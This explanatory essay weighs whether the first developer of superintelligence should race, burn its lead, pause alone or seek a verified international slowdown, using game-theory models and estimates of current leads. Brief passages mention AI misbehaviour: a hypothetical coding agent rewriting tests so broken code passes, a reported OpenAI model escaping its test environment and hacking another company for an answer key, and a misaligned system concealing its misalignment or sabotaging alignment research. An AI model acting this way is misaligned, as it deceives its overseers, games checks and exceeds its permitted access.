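# Should the first developer of superintelligence slow down alone, keep its lead, or wait for a verified international slowdown?

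## What is the choice facing the leading developer?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including mathematics, programming, law and military planning. A chess engine does not qualify, because it beats humans only at chess. Nobody has built a superintelligence yet, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI are among the companies trying. Whichever gets close first will have to choose whether to continue at full speed, use some of its lead for safety work, stop entirely, or press for an agreement that slows every country at once and that each party can verify.

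### The terms

The main reason to slow down is that developers do not yet know how to align a superintelligent system. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals and respect the limits that its developers intend. For example, an aligned coding agent told to make a program pass its tests would fix the program, but a misaligned one might rewrite the tests so that the broken program passes, and a hurried engineer might not notice.

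Loss of control is a situation in which humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system. A small, recoverable example occurred in the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI model under test used unknown software flaws to break out of its test environment, then hacked a separate company, Hugging Face, to look for the answer key. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whose forecasting group is the AI Futures Project, discusses the case in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. OpenAI could still pause training after the incident, but the fear is that nobody could stop a sufficiently capable system.

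Compute is the processing power, mostly specialised chips in large data centres, that developers use to train and run AI. Developers can easily move it from one job to another, so slowing one project does not necessarily slow a company's work overall. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026, the chips allocated to Astra-class training fell by 59 percent in a week, but growth in work on other models offset about 85 percent of the drop, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

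Automated AI research means AI systems doing most of the work of designing and training their successors. For example, an agent proposes a change to the training method, writes the code, runs the experiment, reads the result and starts the next one while a person watches. In the extreme case, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs and develops its own successor with no human help. Many researchers expect gains in AI capability to produce further gains at that point, and they call this an intelligence explosion if it happens quickly.

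The lead is the calendar time the nearest rival would need to reach the leader's current capability. If one company finishes a model in January and its closest competitor matches it in April, the lead in January was three months. "Burning" the lead means spending those months on safety work and resuming development before the rival catches up.

### Why the question is pressing now

In its 2026 post, OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agent labour for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. The company says it has met its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI published a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), in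 November. In October, OpenAI's agents finished 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, up from 23 percent in March, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

Anthropic uses a different measure, the share of its research and development that its model Claude leads. Leading a task means, roughly, that Claude does most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. The company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* puts the share at about 26 percent in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), adds that Claude did none of the measured work fully on its own, and that a separate Claude model assigned the ratings.

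Busy AI agents don't necessarily speed up progress, because compute or human judgement may become the bottleneck. To check whether progress had sped up at Anthropic, METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.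 The size of the speedup is therefore uncertain, but it is harder to doubt that progress sped up, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

When AI research moves at double the old pace, a company that pauses for two months gives up progress that used to take four. It also has less time to decide whether to pause. Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. But CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that experts at a July 2025 workshop, held before any of these figures existed, disagreed about how likely a runaway acceleration was. Some saw AI research tools as a mundane extension of existing software.

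The companies now discuss slowing down in public. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. OpenAI also wrote that month that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. In November Pachocki proposed that laboratories adopt common capability limits and not cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had caught up. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, where he published Anthropic's own data in return and weighed the drawbacks of the measure Pachocki had suggested.

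### Six courses

The most widely discussed set of options comes from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and five co-authors published in July 2026. It names five plans for the United States government rather than for a company.

- Plan D stands for "default" or "do nothing". American companies keep racing each other and China, automate their research as fast as they can, and put AI systems in charge of more and more, including military work. The usual justification is that China will be doing the same.
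- Plan C is "burn the lead". The United States still means to finish first, but it gives up some speed for guardrails and safety work. Kokotajlo thinks this can delay things by no more than a few months, because with a longer delay China wins.
- Plan B is Plan C plus an effort to hold China back, possibly by sabotaging its AI projects. Each month China loses is another month for safety work. The price is an escalating conflict between two nuclear powers.
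- Plan A is a verified slowdown: the United States and China agree to limit the pace of AI development, and each can check that the other is complying. In the scenario they strike the deal in 2029 and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Without the deal it would have come in 2030, by the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario.
- Plan S is "shut it all down". Governments agree to halt the development of more capable AI, where Plan A would let it continue under limits. Kokotajlo expects large parts of the public to demand this.

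These plans overlap. A government might first offer Plan A, then fall back on B, C or D if the talks fail. In the short scenarios for those three plans, the talks fail because the United States will not let China verify American compliance.

The scheme leaves out a sixth course, in which one company stops alone. Unlike a company that burns its lead, which intends to resume while it is still in front, a company that stops alone accepts that others will pass it. The omission follows from the authors' forecast that the winner of the race will have little lead and will not slow down unilaterally to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic took a similar view in June 2026, arguing that a pause by a single laboratory would only change who leads, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. It said it would slow or pause if other frontier developers, meaning the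 companies training the most capable models, verifiably did the same, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. The course still belongs on the list because it is the only way of stopping that a company can adopt without waiting for a rival or a government to agree.

A company can also race, or use up whatever lead it has by slowing down. Plans A, B and S need governments. To support those plans, the leading developer can lobby, publish evidence of danger, or help build the equipment inspectors would use. Kokotajlo urges companies to start work on that equipment now.

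### A company's lead and a country's lead

Much of the argument about burning the lead goes wrong because people mean different leads. Suppose an American company, Alder, reaches a given level of capability in January. Its closest American rival, Birch, gets there in March, and the best Chinese developer, Cedar, in September. Alder's lead over its domestic competition is two months, while the United States' lead over China is eight.

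If Alder alone stops for six months to work on safety, Birch catches up in March and is four months ahead by July. Alder has lost its whole lead, but the national lead has only shrunk from eight months to six, because Birch got to the January level six months before Cedar will. If Washington instead holds both American companies at the January level until July, they restart together two months ahead of Cedar, so the United States can spend six months on safety without losing its lead over China's best developer.

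Cedar's pace may well depend on what the Americans do, although the example assumes that it doesn't. Kokotajlo believes that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. He now thinks that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. If he is right, an American slowdown would push Cedar's date from September towards winter, and the national lead is worth more than it looks.

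Real figures show a similar pattern, though they can't be converted into months. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings from March 2026 based on people voting between models' answers. Anthropic stood at 1,503, xAI at 1,495, Google at 1,494 and OpenAI at 1,481, with the Chinese companies Alibaba at 1,449 and DeepSeek at 1,424. Anthropic led its nearest American rival by 8 points and Alibaba by 54. Neither gap is large, since under the standard formula for such ratings, a 54-point lead means that voters would prefer the leader's answer about 58 percent of the time. The ratings also cover only models that the public can use, and Mowshowitz stresses in the commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the companies hold stronger ones back.

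The plan letters can also cause confusion, because Ryan Greenblatt, who later co-wrote *AI 2040* with five others, had already used some of them differently. In Greenblatt (2025), *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Plan C is a leading company using up its own lead of two to nine months, and Plan B is one to three years of lead that the United States government secures for safety work. The nine-month figure doesn't carry over to Plan C in *AI 2040*, where the actor is a country rather than a company. From here on, the letters have their *AI 2040* meanings unless otherwise noted.

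### What the disagreement turns on

People who share nearly all of this background still recommend opposite courses, largely because they disagree about how hard alignment is. If a few weeks of concentrated work would solve it, Alder's two months are plenty and nobody needs a treaty. Kokotajlo thinks a few months are probably not enough, and that even a decade probably would not be if only humans did the research. A capable misaligned system might notice that it is misaligned and hide this until hiding no longer matters, so developers cannot rely on testing, fixing and repeating. They may also have to stop and redo training several times as capabilities increase, and those delays add up. Kokotajlo also remarks that most things take more than three months, but this is a weaker argument because AI systems would do much of the work at many times human speed. He relies on that speed himself when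 he suggests that a large population of trustworthy AI researchers might finish in a few years. OpenAI likewise hopes that an automated researcher can also do alignment research, but concedes that safety may not keep pace.

The length of the lead is also uncertain. Greenblatt's figure of two to nine months is a planning assumption about a company's lead. Anthropic has argued that the United States might lock in a national lead of 12 to 24 months, but only if it stops China from evading export controls on chips and from training models on the outputs of American ones. Neither figure measures anyone's current lead. Because the best models are unreleased, a leader has to guess how advanced its rivals are, and if it overestimates its lead, it may find out only after it has lost.

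The choice also depends on who is in second place. If a company with the same safety practices overtook the leader, the world would be little worse off, even if the leader's shareholders lost money. If a reckless company did, or a government that would use the technology to dominate others, the result could be worse than if the leader had kept racing. *AI 2040* suggests that the heads of the leading companies may go on because each sees himself as a lesser evil than Xi Jinping or the rival chief executives, but their judgments of one another cannot all be correct.

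Plans A and S depend on whether cheating could be caught. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing AI chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become dangerous. Under those estimates, neither side has to trust the other. But if a hidden project could move much faster, the country that kept the agreement would lose its lead to the one that broke it.

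## What do models of a technology race say about restraint?

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. It suits the leading developer's problem because slowing down is worth far more if the rival slows down too. In the simplest models, two players, which can be companies or governments, each choose to "race" or "slow". A number called a payoff represents how much each player likes each result. Modellers make up the payoffs, so nobody can use these models to predict what Washington or Beijing will do, but they are useful for working out what somebody has to believe before racing makes sense.

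### From a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt

A 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, builds two standard game-theory models from the same quantities. A player who wins the race with an aligned superintelligence gains W, and the other player loses W. If the winner loses control of its system, which happens with probability q, both players lose D. If nobody builds superintelligence, both get 0.

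A player who races alone is sure to win, so it expects (1 − q)W − qD, and the player who slowed expects −(1 − q)W − qD. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so the possible gain and loss cancel out and each expects −qD.

Take Alder and Birch, the two American companies from the earlier example, and let W be 10, D be 90 and q be 5 percent. Alder's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Birch slows | Birch races |
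|---|---|---|
| **Alder slows** | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| **Alder races** | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

Alder does better by racing, whatever Birch does. It gets 5 instead of 0 if Birch slows, and −4.5 instead of −14 if Birch races. The same is true for Birch, so both race and get −4.5, though each would get 0 if both slowed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to slow down can't fix it by itself, because each company would do better by breaking its promise.

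Now raise the chance of losing control to 20 percent and leave everything else alone.

| | Birch slows | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder slows** | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| **Alder races** | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

Alder now loses 10 by racing alone, so if Birch slows, Alder does better to slow too. If Birch races, Alder still does better to race, because −18 is better than −26. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can bring down a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. It has two equilibria, one where both players slow and one where both race. In either, neither player gains by changing only its own choice. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), think that global AI competition already looks more like a stag hunt than a race.

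The game changes when the chance of losing control, q, reaches W/(W + D), because beyond that point racing against a rival who has slowed is no longer worthwhile. With the numbers above, this threshold is 10 percent. For someone who thinks losing control is 99 times as bad as winning is good, it is 1 percent. The commentator Hunter Ash, whom the essay quotes as an opponent, says that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50 percent, but the threshold gets that high only if losing control is no worse than winning is good. A reader commenting on the essay points out that some people may see it that way, since for the ageing head of an AI company the prize might include not dying of old age.

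An agreement has to punish cheats in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt it only has to reassure each side that the other is complying, which is easier. Slowing down is still a mistake in a stag hunt if the rival races. It is the better bet for Alder when p, the probability Alder assigns to Birch slowing, is above (1 − q)W/(qD). At a 20 percent risk, Alder needs to be 44 percent confident that Birch will slow. At 12 percent, just above the risk at which the game becomes a stag hunt, it needs to be 81 percent confident. If losing to a rival meant a loss of 30 instead of 10, the game at 20 percent would still be a stag hunt, because nobody loses the race when both sides slow, but the confidence required would rise from 44 to 62 percent. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) likewise treats restraint as rational only when each side is confident enough that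 the other is constrained too.

The heads of two leading companies have described preferences of roughly this kind. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he said he thought so. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). These answers don't settle which game the companies are in, because a player in a prisoner's dilemma also prefers a mutual slowdown to a mutual race. To tell the games apart, we would need to know whether the companies would still pause if they were sure that nobody could catch them racing.

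*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) still treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. It defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its opponent's, so a state that pauses alone while its opponent races becomes less secure by definition. It leaves out catastrophe on the grounds that defeat by a stronger opponent is an immediate danger and misalignment a later one. Defence ministries may well think this way, but the risk of catastrophe is the point in dispute, so advice that omits it is incomplete.

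A better objection is that restraint requires both players to be worried enough, so the outcome depends on the less worried one. If Alder puts the risk at 20 percent and Birch puts it at 5 percent, Birch races whatever Alder does, and Alder's best reply is to race too.

### Uneven players who can change speed

The tables assume two equal players who choose once. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lets one state start ahead and gives racing a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The temptation to sprint is strongest when the two states are nearly level. When they are further apart, the leader may pause because it is confident and afraid of catastrophe, while the laggard races because the pause gives it a chance to overtake. The paper calls this subversion. A leader who expects a rival to follow its good example could be badly wrong in this case.

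Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) finds that a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), which used human players, finds that people made more unsafe choices when they were behind or saw rivals take risks. Their general appetite for risk predicted little about their choices, but they became more careful when the risk to themselves was high.

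In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any time, as real companies can. Each chooses a speed between zero and a maximum, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits becomes possible. Pacing means advancing no faster than safety research does. If the danger is low, the firms can't sustain pacing. If it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not. At intermediate levels of danger, both are equilibria.

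One of their numerical examples falls in this middle range. Two level firms that pace together each get 0.400, measured in discounted profit relative to today's, and two that race each get 0.345. A firm slightly ahead that slows until its rival catches up, and then resumes racing, gets 0.340 if the rival never slows. Slowing alone therefore loses a little if the rival keeps racing, and the gain if the rival slows too is about ten times as large. Firms in the model cannot speed up safety research, which leaves out one of the main reasons to give up a lead. The model also counts a disaster only as lost profit, so firms that cared about everyone else would find pacing easier to sustain.

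### How much safety racers give up

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. In it, developers choose how much safety to trade for speed on a continuous scale, rather than choosing between racing and slowing. The model has five variables.

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
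- μ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When it is small, a team can overtake a much more skilful one by cutting corners.
- s is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- e is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the chance of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster.

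Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. Against that, it has a 1/n chance of being the winner, in which case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the cost balance when se/μ = 1/n, which gives the equilibrium safety level:

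s = μ/(en), or 1 if that comes out above 1.

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1. If every team knows every team's capability, the best team sets s = Δ/e, also capped at 1, where Δ is its capability lead over the second-best team. This is the highest safety level at which the runner-up would not find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake.

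Suppose Alder has a capability of 0.9 and Birch 0.7, with μ and e both equal to 1. If neither knows any capabilities, including its own, both choose a safety level of 0.5, Alder wins, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. If each knows only its own capability, Alder chooses 0.45 and the risk is 55 percent. If both know both capabilities, Alder limits its safety level to 0.2, the size of its lead, and the risk is 80 percent. But if Birch's capability were only 0.2, full knowledge would let Alder choose 0.7, and the risk would fall to 30 percent.

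The next table averages over every possible draw of capabilities, using the paper's formulas with μ still at 1.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

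Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk, which is a reason for rivals to share discoveries or merge projects. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but can lower it when teams know only their own strength and capability matters a great deal. With μ at 4 and e at 0.5, the risk is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that splitting an industry among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Past a critical number of firms, all of them race even though each expects to be worse off if it reaches the goal.

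The percentages in the table are not forecasts, since nobody knows what μ or e is for OpenAI or China. In the model, teams also cannot stop, and they cannot make or enforce an agreement.

### Is it safer not to know?

In every row of the table, the safest case is the one in which the teams know least. This seems to count against having companies publish their progress or governments inspect each other's data centres. Armstrong and colleagues call this effect an information hazard, but add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

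The effect depends partly on what the rivals learn. Alder's risk rose when it learned that Birch was close behind and fell when it learned that Birch was far behind. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find the same two opposing effects in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*. They also find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes a big difference to who wins.

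Knowing how capable a rival is differs from knowing whether it is keeping its word, and the 2013 model covers only the first. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where firms can respond to what they see, hidden progress makes an agreed pace harder to sustain. A firm that secretly speeds up keeps gaining on its rival until the rival finds out. If full speed is double the agreed pace, a firm that secretly works at full speed for six months ends up three months of full-speed work ahead. Placing outside evaluators inside each company would shorten the time before the rival finds out.

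Even this kind of openness can make restraint less likely. In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent and each firm is unsure whether its rival is rational. If news of a stop travels slowly, racing until disaster can become an equilibrium. Speeding up the news eventually helps, but it also gives each firm a reason to wait for the other to stop first. When the firms trust each other only moderately, a partial improvement in speed can destroy an equilibrium in which both would have stopped early.

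A company that warns about a dangerous capability also hints that it is ahead. In the model in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026), this sometimes leads the rival to speed up, so the most advanced companies withhold warnings more often. Voluntary warnings still reduce the risk of an accident if the company's only reward is that defenders fix the problem. The company would suffer from the accident too, so it warns only when the benefit of the fix outweighs the harm from extra racing. Paying companies to issue warnings can lead them to warn even when it doesn't.

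The information result is a decent argument against publishing up-to-date scores for everyone's unreleased models when no agreement exists, but a weak one against inspections. Ideally, though, an inspector would report whether a company had broken a limit without revealing how close it was to that limit.

### When keeping an agreement pays

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* adds that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits.

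The first claim requires more than both countries being better off if both hold back, since that is also true in a prisoner's dilemma. Either both governments must fear catastrophe enough to be in a stag hunt, or an agreement must make cheating unprofitable. It is hard to assume that both governments have this fear. Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of Defense, has said of military AI that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment, according to *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026).

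The claim also holds best when the rivals are equally matched. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently second, so a freeze at today's levels could be rational for the United States but unacceptable to China. Governments can also sabotage each other, besides racing or slowing down. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models a one-round game between the two countries in which cooperation brings the most growth, but each sabotages the other.

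If the fear isn't there, the second claim has to carry the argument, and a short calculation shows how good verification must be. Let G be what a government gains by cheating without anyone noticing, compared with keeping the agreement, and let K be what it loses if the other side catches it. If the chance of detection is d, cheating is worth (1 − d)G − dK on average. Keeping the agreement is better when that is negative, which means

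d > G/(G + K).

In the first table, a side that cheats without being caught gains 5 (G). If the only penalty for being caught is that the agreement collapses and both sides race, the cheater loses 4.5 (K), and the chance of detection must be at least 5/9.5, or 53 percent, to deter cheating. Sanctions worth another 5.5 would raise K to 10 and lower the threshold to 33 percent. If winning were valuable enough to raise G to 20, the threshold with the same sanctions would be 67 percent.

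This assumes that inspectors catch the cheat in time. If a covert project has already built a head start worth more than all the penalties, K is negative, the formula gives a number above 1, and even certain detection would not deter cheating. So how quickly inspectors could find a secret project matters as much as whether they would find it. In a stag hunt, G is negative as long as the other side complies, so the threshold is zero and inspections serve to reassure each side that the other is complying.

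### A race without a finish line

All of these payoffs depend on there being something to win, and Arbel and Tokson argue that there isn't. The space race had the Moon landing as a goal, but in AI the competitors keep going, and a country could win for good only by conquering its rival or otherwise stopping it from ever catching up.

They also argue that leaders speed up their followers. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it kept the method secret, but the release itself showed that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Followers also train on the leader's outputs. Anthropic has documented more than 16 million exchanges with its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributes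 to three Chinese companies.

If this is right, the case for racing is weaker. With W cut from 10 to 2 in the tables, the game becomes a stag hunt at a risk of about 2 percent instead of 10 percent. A leader that slows down also gives its followers less to copy, and Kokotajlo expects this to apply to China.

The usual reply is that an intelligence explosion would create a finish line. Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted in the LessWrong essay, argued in 2024 that being a few months behind could then mean being behind for good, and that this makes any arms-control agreement unstable. Suppose a follower is always three months behind. If capability, on some measure, doubles every three months, the leader is twice as capable. If automated research cuts the doubling time to two weeks, the same three months make the leader about 90 times as capable, which might be enough for it to disable the follower's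 project before the follower catches up.

Arbel and Tokson answer that returns to research usually diminish, that chips and electricity will become the bottleneck, and that followers will catch up once their own systems start improving themselves. The first two points are fair, but METR found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic for the coming year. The third holds only if the leader does not interfere with its followers in the meantime. An intelligence explosion large enough to decide the race would also leave the winner the least time to check whether its systems were aligned, so it raises W and probably q as well.

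## How much safety work can a lead pay for?

How much a company achieves by using up its lead on safety work depends on how long the lead is, how much alignment work remains, and how much AI systems can speed that work up.

### How to burn a lead

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defended a version of this plan in the autumn of 2026. In his version, safety-minded companies go as fast as they can, build the dangerous system with as much lead time as possible, work on making it safer, and release it "at the last possible moment" before less careful companies beat them. Vitalik Buterin quotes this plan in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) to attack it. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander would prefer a global pause but doubts that one will happen, and he expects much of humanity's chance of a good outcome to come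 from companies carrying out this fallback well.

Supporters would use the lead late because researchers can do more in a month with help from better AI systems. Suppose AI assistance doubles the speed of Alder's safety research this year and will multiply it by ten next year. Alder could use a month of its lead to do two months' worth of unassisted research now, or ten months' worth if it waits until next year.

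Later models are also better subjects for alignment research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone in a significant way. He compares alignment work on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

Waiting is risky because a model good enough to do alignment research may be nearly good enough to sabotage it. Alder has to stop at a system that can help with the research but is still weak enough to contain, and nobody knows whether that range of capability exists or how wide it is.

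The effect of a slowdown also depends on which work Alder stops. It would barely slow down if it held back one big training run but let its researchers and their AI agents keep working. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, models a similar case in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). If a company delays a pretraining run, in which a model learns from a vast body of data, by six weeks but continues its other research, dangerous capabilities arrive only two or three days later, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Waiting 14 days before each new model is used for AI research has a larger effect. If the company did this throughout the acceleration, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

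Kokotajlo described to 80,000 Hours a sequence of safety work for Plan A, and a shorter pause could follow the same order. Developers begin with control, in which independently trained AI systems watch one another while adversarial teams keep trying to defeat the defences. Next they use better data, redesigned training and interpretability (working out what is happening inside a model) to try to produce AI researchers that are honest, cooperative and as capable as top human experts. They then put huge numbers of these researchers to work on alignment, aiming to design systems that people can understand thoroughly or even prove safe. Each stage relies on the one before it, so a company that rushed the early stages would have a large AI workforce it couldn't trust.

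Alder must also decide when to resume. It needs to keep part of its lead in reserve, because its estimate of the lead may be wrong and because it needs time to build what it has learned into the next model. It could also slow down instead of stopping. With a six-month lead and a two-month reserve, it could halt for four months or run at half speed for eight. Birch ends up two months behind either way if its pace doesn't change, but at half speed the safety team gets twice as long, with models that improve as it works. Lifland recommends something like this for the United States if talks with China fail, with development going as slowly as possible without losing.

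The reserve may keep shrinking after the restart. Kokotajlo expects safety to keep taking extra time and money, as seat belts and airbags do in a car. If Alder's safer methods make it 20 percent slower than Birch, a two-month reserve lasts ten months.

A rule for resuming is also hard to follow. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that a company pause its capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody else pauses. Irving points out that this would require the company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies tend not to do. A company using up its lead has the same difficulty, because it has to notice that a rival is two months away even if the rival has published nothing.

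### How long are the leads today?

Before anyone can budget with benchmark scores, they have to turn them into months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) borrows a method from exam design called item response theory. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has a capability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

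p = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI (2026) fitted this formula to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, drew a trend line through each country's best models, and compared the dates when the two lines reached the same level. In April 2026 DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model CAISI had tested, scored 800, give or take 28. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, with the same margin of error. Each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

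Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, builds a similar index. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the blogger scaling01 applied it to Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July. Britain's AI Security Institute measures only hacking ability, and it restates its July estimate in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Some of these comparisons are between countries, and others are between closed models and "open-weight" ones, which anyone can download and run.

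| Measurement | What it compares | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Chinese models with the best American ones | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Open-weight models with closed ones | 4 on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, on CAISI's tests | about 8 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, on DeepSeek's reported results | about 2 |
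| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3, on Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3, on the Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight models, on hacking tasks | 4 to 7 |

Much of the spread in these estimates comes from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a widely used set of science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI keeps private, DeepSeek's model scored 44 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Kimi K3 did well on the benchmarks Moonshot selected, but Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that it averaged 32.2 percent in a joint American and British government test of hacking skill, where top American models averaged 76.2. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58 percent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems,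 and scaling01 regards it as a measure of everyday usefulness. The estimates of four to eight months therefore deserve more weight than those of one or two.

Press reports often give the gap as a percentage instead. Caixin Global (2026) put it at 2.7 percent, using Stanford's figures, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Neither figure shows how many weeks a developer could stop without losing its lead.

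Even the better estimates are rough. The 90 percent confidence interval for Kimi K3 on Epoch AI's index runs from 153.9 to 158.2. The best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so that interval covers nearly four months of progress. The four-month open-weight gap is also an eight-point gap, which would take about seven months to close at that rate. With this much uncertainty, a two-month reserve looks small.

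Most of these figures also measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, but a company deciding whether to stop needs to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations on 7 April 2026, and scaling01 projected that Chinese models would catch up with it 8.6 to 11 months after that release, between late December and early March. Hacking ability seems to have spread faster. AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, performed comparably to Claude Mythos 5, released in June, on three new simulated networks, though neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

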